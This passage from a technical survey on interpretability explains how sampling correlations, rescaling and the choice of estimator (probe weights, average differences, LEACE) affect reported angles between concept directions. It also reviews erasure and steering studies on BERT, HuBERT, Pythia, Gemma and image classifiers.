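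Whether training removes this freedom depends on the penalty on large values. If the penalty applies only to the predictions, every rescaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues show that, when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions makes every pair of different items orthogonal. Each item would then seem similar only to itself, although the model's recommendations would be the same. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change the cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

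In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, different rescalings of the same solution gave very different cosine similarities between items. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, which combine several kinds of regularization in different layers, and caution against using cosine similarity blindly.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the coordinates generally breaks this condition, which rules out the rescaled solutions. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions. Bouhsine gives CLIP as an example of a network that normalises during training.

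If enough vectors point in varied directions, the only invertible matrices that keep all their lengths at 1 are rotations and reflections, which don't change angles. In 512 dimensions, 131,328 vectors in general position are enough, and developers train networks like CLIP on far more images than that. Cosines at CLIP's output therefore have a clear basis in its training, while those at a hidden layer of an ordinary classifier depend on less visible choices, such as the penalty on its weights.

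Another reason to take angles seriously is that they affect how well a probe trained on incomplete data generalises, as the earlier examples with a missing blue square showed. In the toy network's original coordinates, a colour probe trained without the blue square classifies it correctly, but it would classify it as red if the cosine were raised to 0.9. If later layers or new probes will learn from a network's representations as they stand, the cosine in those coordinates is relevant to how well they will generalise, though it gives no further evidence about which information is present.

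### Perpendicular directions with dependent readings

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, proved that a zero cosine between two concept vectors does not imply that the concepts vary independently, and that independence does not imply a zero cosine. They wanted to know which concepts a classifier uses, and considered whether a concept can matter even if its vector is orthogonal to the classifier's weights.

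For points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere with radius 1, the first two coordinates have a correlation of 0, but they are still dependent because the squares of all three coordinates must add up to 1. The second coordinate can be anything from −1 to 1 when the first is 0, but must lie between −0.436 and 0.436 when the first is 0.9. A classifier that scores inputs by their second coordinate would therefore give less extreme scores to inputs with a high first coordinate, even though the two directions are orthogonal.

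Vectors that are not orthogonal can also give independent readings. Suppose two readings use the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. On the four points (1, 0.5), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −0.5), the first reading is 1, 1, −1, −1 and the second is 1, −1, 1, −1. If the points are equally common, knowing one reading gives no information about the other. These points differ in length, but Teneggi and Sulam show that the same is possible with points of length 1 in three or more dimensions.

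Many networks normalise their representations, which puts them on a sphere and makes their coordinates dependent. This dependence is tiny in hundreds of dimensions with evenly spread variance, because each coordinate accounts for little of the total length. It matters more when a few directions hold most of the variance. To find out whether a model's output depends on a concept, Teneggi and Sulam test the readings directly, using a statistical procedure that bets repeatedly against independence and rejects it once the winnings are large enough.

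### Labels a probe can fit by chance

Linear probes also have a chance level. Take *d* + 1 points in *d* dimensions that do not all lie in one hyperplane, and label each of them 1 or −1 in any way. A probe has *d* weights and a constant, so fitting every label means solving *d* + 1 equations in *d* + 1 unknowns, which is always possible for such points. A probe on a 768-dimensional representation can therefore fit 769 images perfectly even if their labels are random. With twice as many points in general position, a probe can still separate half of all possible labellings.

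Accuracy on the training images is therefore useful evidence only when there are many more images than dimensions. Testing on held-out images removes this problem for coin-toss labels, because a probe can't predict them for new images.

A linear probe can still do well on held-out images by memorising combinations of attributes. Suppose a network assigns an unrelated vector to each of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten digits, and places all images of a combination close to its vector. In 512 dimensions, a linear probe can separate the 100 clusters into any groups. It would classify the colour of new images perfectly, even though the red clusters would have nothing in common. Balancing the data does not prevent this, because every combination appears in both training and testing.

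Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced *control tasks* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary the same random label wherever it appeared, so a probe can succeed on new sentences only by learning which word has which label. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of speech than probes on the second, but those on the second were much more selective.

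For the colour-and-digit grid, the equivalent control assigns a random label to each of the 100 combinations and tests the probe on new images. On the network with 100 unrelated vectors, the control accuracy would be as high as the real accuracy, so selectivity would be zero. If each representation is instead the sum of a colour vector and a digit vector, the 100 combinations fit into at most 19 dimensions. A linear probe can then perfectly fit fewer than one in a billion of the possible two-way labellings, but it can still read colour if the colour vectors are distinct enough. High selectivity would therefore provide evidence of structure, which balanced probe accuracy alone cannot do.

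The remaining comparison is with an untrained encoder. Colour is easy to read from pixels, for instance by comparing the total amounts of red and blue. If a layer of random weights is linear and loses no information, it is an invertible change of coordinates, so by the earlier argument a probe on its output can do as well as a probe on the pixels. High accuracy for colour would not be a result of training in that case. Training can even make a property harder for a probe to read, as it did for speaker identity in the later layers of two speech models described earlier.

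## Comparisons of methods for estimating a concept's direction

Researchers have to estimate a concept's direction from a sample of inputs, and both the sample and the method affect the angles they report. The estimated cosine between two concepts can be 0.8 when the network stores them at right angles, or 0 when it stores them at a cosine of −0.8.

### Correlated concepts in the sample

Suppose a network represents each object as

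**z** = *c*₁**a** + *c*₂**b**,

where *c*₁ is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and *c*₂ is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The steps **a** and **b** have length 1 and are perpendicular. Each colour and each shape makes up half of the sample, but colour and shape have a correlation of ρ. Red squares and blue circles together then make up a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the images.

Among the red objects, the average of *c*₂ is ρ. The average representation of a red object is therefore **a** + ρ**b**, and that of a blue one is −**a** − ρ**b**. The difference vectors for colour and shape are

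**d**₁ = 2(**a** + ρ**b**) and **d**₂ = 2(**b** + ρ**a**).

Their dot product is 8ρ, and each has a squared length of 4(1 + ρ²), so their cosine is

2ρ / (1 + ρ²).

If three-quarters of the red objects are squares, ρ is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.8. This overlap comes entirely from the sample, since the network has not mixed the two concepts. For small correlations, the cosine is about twice the correlation, as in the earlier example of tones and phones, where a correlation of 0.1 gave a cosine of 0.2.

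The effect is larger when one concept has a longer step. If the shape step is five times as long as the colour step, a correlation of 0.1 produces a cosine of about 0.47, because the average for red includes half a unit of shape. A correlation can also hide an overlap. If the two steps have length 1 and a cosine of −0.8, a correlation of 0.5 makes the difference vectors exactly perpendicular.

When every combination appears in the sample, one remedy is to average the red squares and the red circles separately, then take the mean of the two averages with equal weight, which gives **a** exactly. Another is to fit each coordinate of the representation to both labels at once by linear regression. This works even if one of the four combinations is missing, as long as the representation is additive. Like balancing the data, both remedies need labels for the second concept.

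### Why classifier weights point elsewhere

The other common estimate of a concept's direction is the weight vector of a linear probe. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.6 between the steps, the cosine between the weights was −0.6 because each probe had to cancel the other concept's effect. The weights also cancel any other signal that would add noise to the probe's output.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, illustrate this in two dimensions. The concept moves a point from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Every point also has a little random noise in each coordinate, with variance σ², and a distracting signal with variance 1 along a line at an adjustable angle. If this line points along (sin τ, cos τ), the best weights are proportional to (1, *w*₂), with

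*w*₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ).

For a distracting signal along the diagonal (τ = 45°) and σ² = 0.1, the weights are (1, −0.83). Compared with weights of (1, 0), the gap between the two groups' average scores is still 1, but the variance within each group falls from 0.60 to 0.18. The second weight only subtracts the distracting signal, which turns the weight vector about 40 degrees away from the direction in which the concept moves the points. The difference between the two groups' averages stays at (1, 0), apart from sampling error, because the distracting signal is equally common in both groups and cancels.

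The two estimates also respond differently to rescaling. Pahde and colleagues prove that multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 makes the average difference in that coordinate 1,000 times larger, but makes its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression 1,000 times smaller. The vector of average differences scales with the representations, so it still describes how the concept moves them. Pahde and colleagues loosely call this invariance to scaling.

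### Tests against a known direction

To test which estimate is more accurate in real networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts they could add to an image and remove again. These were timestamps pasted onto some photographs of skin lesions, raised brightness in some X-rays of hands, and exchangeable parts of computer-drawn birds. Subtracting the network's representation of an image without the concept from its representation of the same image with the concept gives the true direction for that image.

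Average differences had a higher cosine with the concept's true direction than the weights of a support vector machine did, in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and for all three sets of images. Rescaling the coordinates beforehand brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the average differences were still closer. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what they are trained to do.

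The test somewhat favours average differences, because its target is a difference between representations. Using the vectors gives more convincing evidence. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that learned to rely on the timestamp as a shortcut for melanoma, then trained them further with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated timestamp direction. The table gives the accuracy when every test image has a timestamp.

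| Network | No correction | Best of four kinds of classifier weights | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain was large for VGG16 and small for two of the other networks. VGG16's accuracy on clean images fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. For real sticking plasters in the photographs, the choice of vector made almost no difference to accuracy, partly because the plasters had little effect on most of the networks to begin with.

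Researchers also use concept vectors to test whether a network's output depends on a concept. The usual score, TCAV, is the share of a class's images for which a small move along the concept vector raises the output for that class. A value near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence. In a two-dimensional example, Pahde and colleagues built a classifier whose output did not depend on the concept. The sensitivity along the average difference was always 0, while the sensitivity along the classifier weights changed with the angle of the distracting signal.

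The reverse case was also tested with the birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape, and all other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. Average differences gave the most extreme possible scores for VGG16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18, while classifier weights did so only for ResNet18.

Pahde and colleagues do recommend weights for deciding whether a concept is present in an image. But it is a mistake to treat the angle between two weight vectors as the angle between the directions in which the two concepts change the representation.

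### Vectors that stand for two concepts at once

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) asked whether a concept vector taken from classifier weights and labelled "striped" represents only stripes. They call a vector for one concept *entangled* with a second concept if every example of the second concept scores higher along the vector than every example without that concept. A sensitivity score for the first concept would then include the effect of the second without the researcher noticing.

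The definition is very strict. In the sample with a correlation of 0.5, the difference vector for colour is proportional to (1, 0.5), which gives a red circle a score of 0.5 and a blue square a score of −0.5. Not every square outscores every circle, so the vector is not entangled with shape under this definition, even though its cosine with the difference vector for shape is 0.8. The classifiers behind concept vectors typically reach only 80–95% accuracy, so most of them do not perfectly separate even their own concept. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues look for entanglement in a table of cosines between concept vectors.

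The synthetic image dataset Elements lets researchers set the colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position of every object. They can also choose the images that train the network separately from those that define the concept vector. Entanglement can come from either set, since the network may have learned to represent two concepts together, or the examples used to define the vector may contain both.

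The estimated direction depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. In the toy network from the first section, red objects of both shapes average (1, 0). If all the non-red examples are blue circles, at (−1, −1), the difference vector is (2, 1), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the shape axis. If they are blue objects of both shapes, the difference vector is (2, 0), which has a cosine of 0. Nicolson and colleagues re-examined a published use of concept vectors in skin cancer diagnosis and found that the choice of negative examples could substantially change a vector's meaning, and that entangled concepts made the resulting explanations uninterpretable.

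A concept vector can also encode position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues use this effect deliberately, building a separate vector for each position and comparing the network's sensitivity to them. They recommend checking related concepts for expected dependencies before interpreting any score.

### One direction for writing, another for reading

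Weights and average differences can also be treated as two halves of one description. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, give each concept an *encoding direction*, along which the network adds the concept to the representation, and a *decoding direction*, which recovers how much of the concept is there. In their model, the representation of an image patch is

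**x** = α₁**s**₁ + α₂**s**₂ + … + distractors + constant,

where **s**ᵢ is the encoding direction of concept *i* and αᵢ is the amount of it in the patch. A decoding direction **w**ᵢ recovers αᵢ, up to a constant, if **w**ᵢ · **s**ᵢ = 1 and **w**ᵢ is perpendicular to every distractor and to every *other* concept's encoding direction.

This condition does not require the encoding directions to be perpendicular to one another. The probe weights in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.6 meet this condition once scaled.

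A concept's encoding direction can be estimated from its decoding direction by dividing the covariance between the representations and the decoding direction's readings by the variance of those readings. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that this assumes the amounts of different concepts vary independently, which is false for concepts that exclude one another. Suppose every patch shows a car, a tree or a boat, all equally common, and the three encoding directions are perpendicular. The estimate for "car", which is the average difference between patches with and without a car, is then the car direction minus half the tree direction and half the boat direction. The estimates for "car" and "tree" have a cosine of −0.5, for the same reason as in the first derivation.

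They correct for this by using only patches that contain the concept and measuring how the representation changes as the reading for "car" rises. This removes the bias if the remaining amounts are independent among those patches, which they assume. The method also requires a concept that comes in degrees, because it divides by the variance of the reading, which is zero if every car has the same reading.

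One method learns each concept's decoding and encoding directions without labels, by grouping image patches so that each patch belongs to only a few groups. An extra term in the training objective penalises any overlap between one concept's decoding direction and another's encoding direction. In a synthetic test with three known concepts, three classes defined by pairs of concepts, and two patches per image, each of the three learned detectors matched a different true concept. The distinction between decoding and encoding directions also explains most of the results in the broadest comparison of estimators so far.

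### Four measures and five estimators

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, start from the observation that any subspace can be declared a concept's subspace, so one has to check what it contains. They split each representation into the part inside the subspace and the part outside, and train linear probes on each part. This gives four measures:

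| Measure | What the probe predicts | Where | Score | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept itself | Inside | Accuracy | As high as in the full space |
| Leakage | The concept itself | Outside | Accuracy | No better than guessing the commonest value |
| Purity | Another concept | Inside | Error rate | As high as when guessing |
| Interference | Another concept | Outside | Error rate | As low as in the full space |

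The subspace contains the concept if retention is high and leakage is low, and is disentangled from the other concept if purity is high and interference is low. Studies of concept erasure usually report only leakage and interference, while ordinary probing studies report something closer to retention.

The five estimators differ in how they choose the subspace:

- *Multinomial logistic regression* uses the weight vectors of an ordinary linear probe.
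- *Linear discriminant analysis* uses the directions with the most variance between concept values relative to the variance within them.
- *Centroid principal components* uses the average representation for each value, as in the speech study by Liu and colleagues described earlier.
- The *covariance* method uses the covariance between the representation and the labels.
- *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, whitens the covariance first and then removes the concept with a slanted projection.

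The first two yield decoding directions and the next two yield encoding directions. The covariance with a label is proportional to the average for that value minus the overall average, so the third and fourth methods select almost the same subspace. LEACE uses both kinds of direction. For a concept with two values, let **d** be the difference vector, Σ the covariance matrix of the representations and **w** = Σ⁻¹**d** the weights that discriminant analysis would choose. LEACE replaces each representation **x** (minus the overall average) with

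**x** − (**w** · **x** / **w** · **d**) **d**.

It measures the concept along **w** and removes it along **d**. In Pahde and colleagues' example with the diagonal distractor, **d** is (1, 0) and **w** is (1, −0.83).

That example also shows why the choice of direction to remove matters. If the noise is normally distributed, a linear probe is right about 88% of the time before any removal. Removing the direction of the probe's weights, (1, −0.83), leaves the two groups' averages 0.64 apart, and a new linear probe is still right about 62% of the time. Removing (1, 0) instead makes the averages equal, and a new linear probe can do no better than 50%. LEACE also reduces accuracy to 50% but moves the points less, because it uses the decoding direction to estimate how much of each point is due to the concept and subtracts only that.

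For concepts with more values, the same algebra shows that linear probes recover the same information inside the LEACE subspace as inside the discriminant analysis subspace. Outside the LEACE subspace, they recover the same information as they do outside the covariance method's subspace. LEACE should therefore match discriminant analysis in retention and purity, and the covariance method in leakage and interference.

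Naowarat and colleagues also split the data into three parts, one to find the subspace, one to train the probes and one to test them. Earlier erasure studies often used the same data to find the subspace and train the probes. LEACE is guaranteed to have no leakage on that data, but the guarantee doesn't cover new data.

### Gender and profession in BERT

The first test used BERT's representations of short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions. All figures are percentages.

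| Estimator | Gender: retention | Gender: leakage | Profession: retention | Profession: leakage | Profession: purity | Profession: interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Centroid components | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
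| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random subspace | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The figures for LEACE follow the predicted pattern almost exactly. A few retention scores exceed the ideal because probes with fewer dimensions generalise slightly better to new biographies.

Logistic regression and LEACE both find a subspace with high retention, from which a probe can read gender almost perfectly. But a new probe still identifies gender 98.7% of the time after the logistic regression subspace is removed, compared with 58.6% after the LEACE subspace is removed. The covariance and centroid methods leave as little gender information behind as LEACE, so the difference is between methods that estimate encoding directions and those that estimate decoding directions. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept may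 have several subspaces with high retention, and that findings about the geometry of one need not hold for another. Much of the earlier work on the geometry of concepts used estimators chosen for retention alone.

They take the leftover information as a sign that BERT represents gender redundantly. The two-dimensional example suggests that redundancy isn't needed to explain it, because information remains after removing the probe's weights even though the network stores the concept along a single direction. BERT's high leakage after logistic regression shows only that gender can be read in many ways, not that BERT stores it in several places. Removing a single covariance direction lowers accuracy to 58.6%, which fits this interpretation.

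The degree of disentanglement depended on which concept's subspace was tested. Every method's gender subspace looked almost perfectly separate from profession. Under LEACE, a probe restricted to the gender subspace got 70.0% of professions wrong, no better than guessing, and removing that subspace raised the error on profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. LEACE's profession subspace, however, contained information about gender. A probe restricted to it predicted gender with an error of 26.6%, compared with 46.5% from guessing, and removing it raised the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

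The number of dimensions explains much of this. Gender has two values here, so it needs only one direction. One number cannot distinguish 28 professions, so purity is high almost automatically, and removing one direction out of hundreds rarely does much damage. The profession subspace has up to 28 directions and is far more likely to include some gender information. A study that measured only the gender side would therefore report clean separation.

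The sample may also contribute to the overlap between the gender and profession directions. If men and women are unequally represented in the professions, the average vector for a profession includes some of the gender step, by the formula at the start of this section. Methods that use these averages would then remove part of the gender direction along with profession, however the network represents the two concepts. Repeating the measurement with equal numbers of men and women in every profession would show how much of the overlap remains.

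Fine-tuning BERT to predict professions raised leakage after LEACE to 68.5% for gender and 38.0% for profession. It also spread information about profession so widely that a random subspace retained all of it, with 84.1% accuracy, the same as in the full space. High retention of this information in the fine-tuned model therefore does not show whether a method has found the right subspace.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

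Naowarat and colleagues then returned to speech, using layer 11 of HuBERT and audiobook recordings. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 speakers, then trained the probes on 240 minutes of speech by another 40 speakers and tested them on 100 minutes from that second group. Both groups used the same 39 phones, so the phone subspace had to work for familiar phones in new voices, while the speaker subspace had to work for new speakers.

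| Estimator | Phones: retention | Phones: leakage | Speakers: retention | Speakers: leakage | Speakers: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 |
| Centroid components | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 |
| Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 |
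| Random subspace | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 |
| Ideal | 87.8 | 7.8 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 |

LEACE's phone subspace keeps most of the information about phones, and removing it makes phones much harder to identify. Naowarat and colleagues call this strong containment, although the accuracy after removal, 29.6%, is still almost four times chance. No method works well for speakers. After LEACE removes the speaker subspace, a probe can still identify the right speaker out of 40 more than half of the time.

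Removing one concept hardly affects the other, whichever method one uses. The error on phones is between 12.4% and 12.5% after removing any of the speaker subspaces, against 12.2% in the full space. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for other speech models. But a probe confined to the centroid-based speaker subspace, the kind they used, still identifies about 61% of phones correctly. A random subspace of the same size does nearly as well, at about 58%, because HuBERT encodes phones so widely that almost any 40 directions carry some information about them. So even if removing one concept's directions barely affects the other concept, those directions may still carry information about it.

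To test whether the small sample caused the failure for speakers, Naowarat and colleagues first deliberately estimated the LEACE subspace from the same 40 speakers used to train the probes. Leakage dropped to 2.7%, which is chance level. They then used 1,172 other speakers and increased the number of directions from 40 to 700, out of HuBERT's 768.

| Speakers used | Directions removed | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
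|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

With 40 directions removed, using nearly 30 times as many speakers reduced leakage only from 54.4% to 39.7%. Getting it below 10% required removing several hundred directions, by which point the "speaker subspace" made up more than half of the space and contained a good deal of phonetic information. Even so, the probe's error on phones was only 17.1% with 500 directions removed, and it did not rise sharply until fewer than about 100 remained.

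The results for phones and speakers probably differ because English has a fixed set of phones, all of which the sample covered, while the set of speakers is open-ended. A new voice can differ from the sampled ones in ways the sample never showed, so the 40 averages describe those 40 speakers well but other speakers poorly. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other open-ended concepts, such as faces. Choosing another layer did not help either, since the early layers of HuBERT had higher speaker retention but also higher leakage.

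### What a reported cosine depends on

The effects of the sample and the estimator can combine. The table compares two estimators on three networks that each store two binary concepts as steps of length 1. The representations include random noise with variance 1 in every direction, and the samples are large enough to make estimation error negligible. The probe weights come from least-squares regression.

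| Correlation in the sample | Cosine between the network's steps | Cosine between average differences | Cosine between probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.36 |

Only average differences from balanced data give the right answer. In the second row, comparing probe weights would make two concepts at an angle of 53 degrees look nearly orthogonal. In the third, comparing average differences would make two strongly overlapping concepts look exactly orthogonal.

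Researchers who claim that concepts are orthogonal should therefore report the number of examples for each combination of concept values, including examples that lack the concept, and whether the vectors are average differences or weights. For subspaces, they should also report the number of dimensions and how removing each concept affects the other, since the two effects can differ as much as they did for gender and profession. If the concept is open-ended, the test should include values that were not used to estimate the subspace.

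## Tests that change one concept and watch the others

Even a well-estimated concept direction shows only where a researcher can read the concept, because the network's later layers may not use that information. For example, an encoder might store the typeface of a scanned page while the later layers predict the next word without using it. A probe could identify the typeface every time, but changing that part of the representation would not change any predictions. To learn what a network does with a direction, researchers have to change the representation along it and run the remaining layers.

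*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a steering vector can reliably control a model's behaviour without the concept being shown to be a variable in the model's own computation. Strong steering can also push a representation outside the range that ordinary inputs produce.

### Sentences with four labels

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of evidence for the same concepts. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a fixed grammar and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could set the correlation between two values, such as science and positive sentiment, by repeating some kinds of sentence. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlations.

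On these sentences, linear probes on the middle layer of two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, were almost perfectly accurate for their own concept and at chance for the others. The chance scores follow from the probes' accuracy on their own concepts. In balanced data, tense doesn't predict voice, so a perfect tense probe scores 50% on voice however the network arranges the two concepts.

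Mueller and colleagues also tested methods that find directions without labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that turns a representation into a longer list of numbers, many of them zero, and then rebuilds the representation from that list. Each number is the value of a *feature*, which has its own vector. To rebuild the representation, the autoencoder multiplies each feature's vector by its value and adds the results. It is trained to do this accurately with few nonzero values, and researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one concept.

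The features scored high on the disentanglement part of DCI, so most mattered for only one concept. They scored low on completeness because each concept was spread over several features. Probes restricted to a few features generally needed about ten before their performance levelled off. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single feature might change its own concept too little, but would not affect the other concepts.

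### Steering one feature at a time

For each concept value, they chose the feature that correlated with it most strongly, set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data, and ran the model. Separately trained linear probes on the final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If *E*ᵢⱼ is the size of the change in value *j* after steering the feature for value *i*, the two scores are

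selectivity of feature *i* = *E*ᵢᵢ / Σⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ

independence of concept value *i* = *E*ᵢᵢ / Σⱼ *E*ⱼᵢ

where *j* runs over the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with the total of its side effects. Independence compares the effect of a value's own feature with the total effect that all the other features have on it. Both can exceed 1.

The table gives the means for three kinds of autoencoder. The ReLU type sets negative entries to zero, the Top-K type keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, and the shift type learns from differences between pairs of sentences.

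| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Selectivity: Pythia | Selectivity: Gemma | Independence: Pythia | Independence: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

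Nine of the twelve mean selectivities lie between 0.25 and 0.50. The best single feature reached 1.29, so a few concepts can be changed with fairly little effect on the others. The ratios make the side effects look worse than they are, because the denominator adds up many of them. For example, a sentiment feature can disturb eight values of the other concepts. Its average side effect is then half the size of the intended effect at a selectivity of 0.25, and a quarter at 0.50. These side effects are still far larger than expected from the probes and the disentanglement scores.

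Correlated training data does not seem to be the main cause. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, mean selectivity went up in four of the six comparisons. Choosing features by their estimated influence on the final-layer probes, instead of by correlation, made the effects larger and selectivity slightly lower.

One weakness is that probes also measured the outcome. Mueller and colleagues checked that these probes were accurate on ordinary sentences, but setting a feature to five times its maximum produces representations unlike any the probes were trained or tested on. Some of the side effects could be probe errors and might not appear in the text the model writes.

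### Additive effects are not right angles

Mueller and colleagues call two features *disjoint* if steering both at once changes a concept by the sum of the two separate changes:

Δ(both) = Δ(first) + Δ(second)

They compared the two sides at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. *R*² was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder and model they report.

Disjointness in this sense means that effects add up. It does not mean that the cosine between the features is small, or that either feature leaves the other concept alone. Suppose the steering vectors for colour and shape are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the later layers turn a representation (*x*, *y*) into these scores:

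colour = *x* + 0.5*y*, shape = *y* − 0.5*x*

Steering colour raises the colour score by 1 and lowers the shape score by 0.5. Steering shape raises the shape score by 1 and the colour score by 0.5. Steering both raises the colour score by 1.5 and the shape score by 0.5, which equals the sum of the separate effects. Each vector therefore changes both scores, even though the effects are additive and the vectors are perpendicular.

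Steering can also change one concept without affecting the other when the cosine between their steering vectors is large. In the earlier example with steps of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), steering along either step has no side effect if later layers read each concept with the probe weights that do not respond to the other. The side effect depends on the angle between the added vector and the direction in which later layers read the other concept, rather than on the angle between the two steering vectors.

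Mueller and colleagues also describe disjoint features as acting on non-overlapping subspaces, but the additivity test cannot show this, because effects in a linear network add up whatever the angles between the features. Additivity may even be automatic for the shift autoencoders, because they work on the final layer, where the measuring probes are, and a linear probe's score for a sum of two vectors is the sum of its scores for each. If nothing non-linear comes between the autoencoders and the probes, the low selectivity of these features cannot come from mixing in later layers. It must arise because the feature vectors (encoding directions) are not perpendicular to the probes' weights for other concepts (decoding directions).

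### Beards and neckties

If the vectors are at fault, better vectors might help. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together there, because both are common in pictures of men, and their concept vectors point in similar directions. The orthogonality score for concept *i* is

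*O*ᵢ = 1 − (mean of |cos(**c**ᵢ, **c**ⱼ)| over all other concepts *j*)

A score of 1 means the concept is perpendicular to all the others. Because the score uses a mean cosine, it can be high even when the concept is far from perpendicular to one of them.

To raise the score, Erogullari and colleagues leave the network alone and retrain only the vectors, minimising

*L* = *L*(fit) + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

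The first term keeps each vector close to the usual estimate, which is based on average differences. In the second term, the rows of *C* are the concept vectors and *CC*ᵀ contains the cosines between them, so the penalty is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

For two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, the concept vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 rounds of training. On average, they still ranked images with a concept above images without it nearly as well as before, but the change varied by concept. In VGG16, the vector for "pale skin" improved most and the one for "young" worsened most. With a very large α, the vectors became orthogonal but stopped matching their concepts.

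Erogullari and colleagues then used the vectors to insert a concept with a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses a face into a vector and can generate a face from an edited vector. The ordinary necktie vector added a tie, but also moustaches and glasses. The orthogonal one added the tie with much less change to the rest of the face. They showed this in example pictures but did not count the side effects over a larger set.

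For the removal test, a timestamp was pasted onto 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on it. A white box was also pasted onto half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector raised accuracy slightly when every test image had a timestamp, but sharply lowered it on clean images. Removing the orthogonal vector instead gave good accuracy in both cases.

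The sampling effect described earlier probably explains much of this. The box is 40 percentage points more common on images with a timestamp, so the average difference for "timestamp" includes 0.4 of the step for "box". Timestamps are also 80 times as common on images of blond people, so the timestamp vector contains part of the blond-hair direction, which the classifier needs. Making the vectors perpendicular removes some of this contamination.

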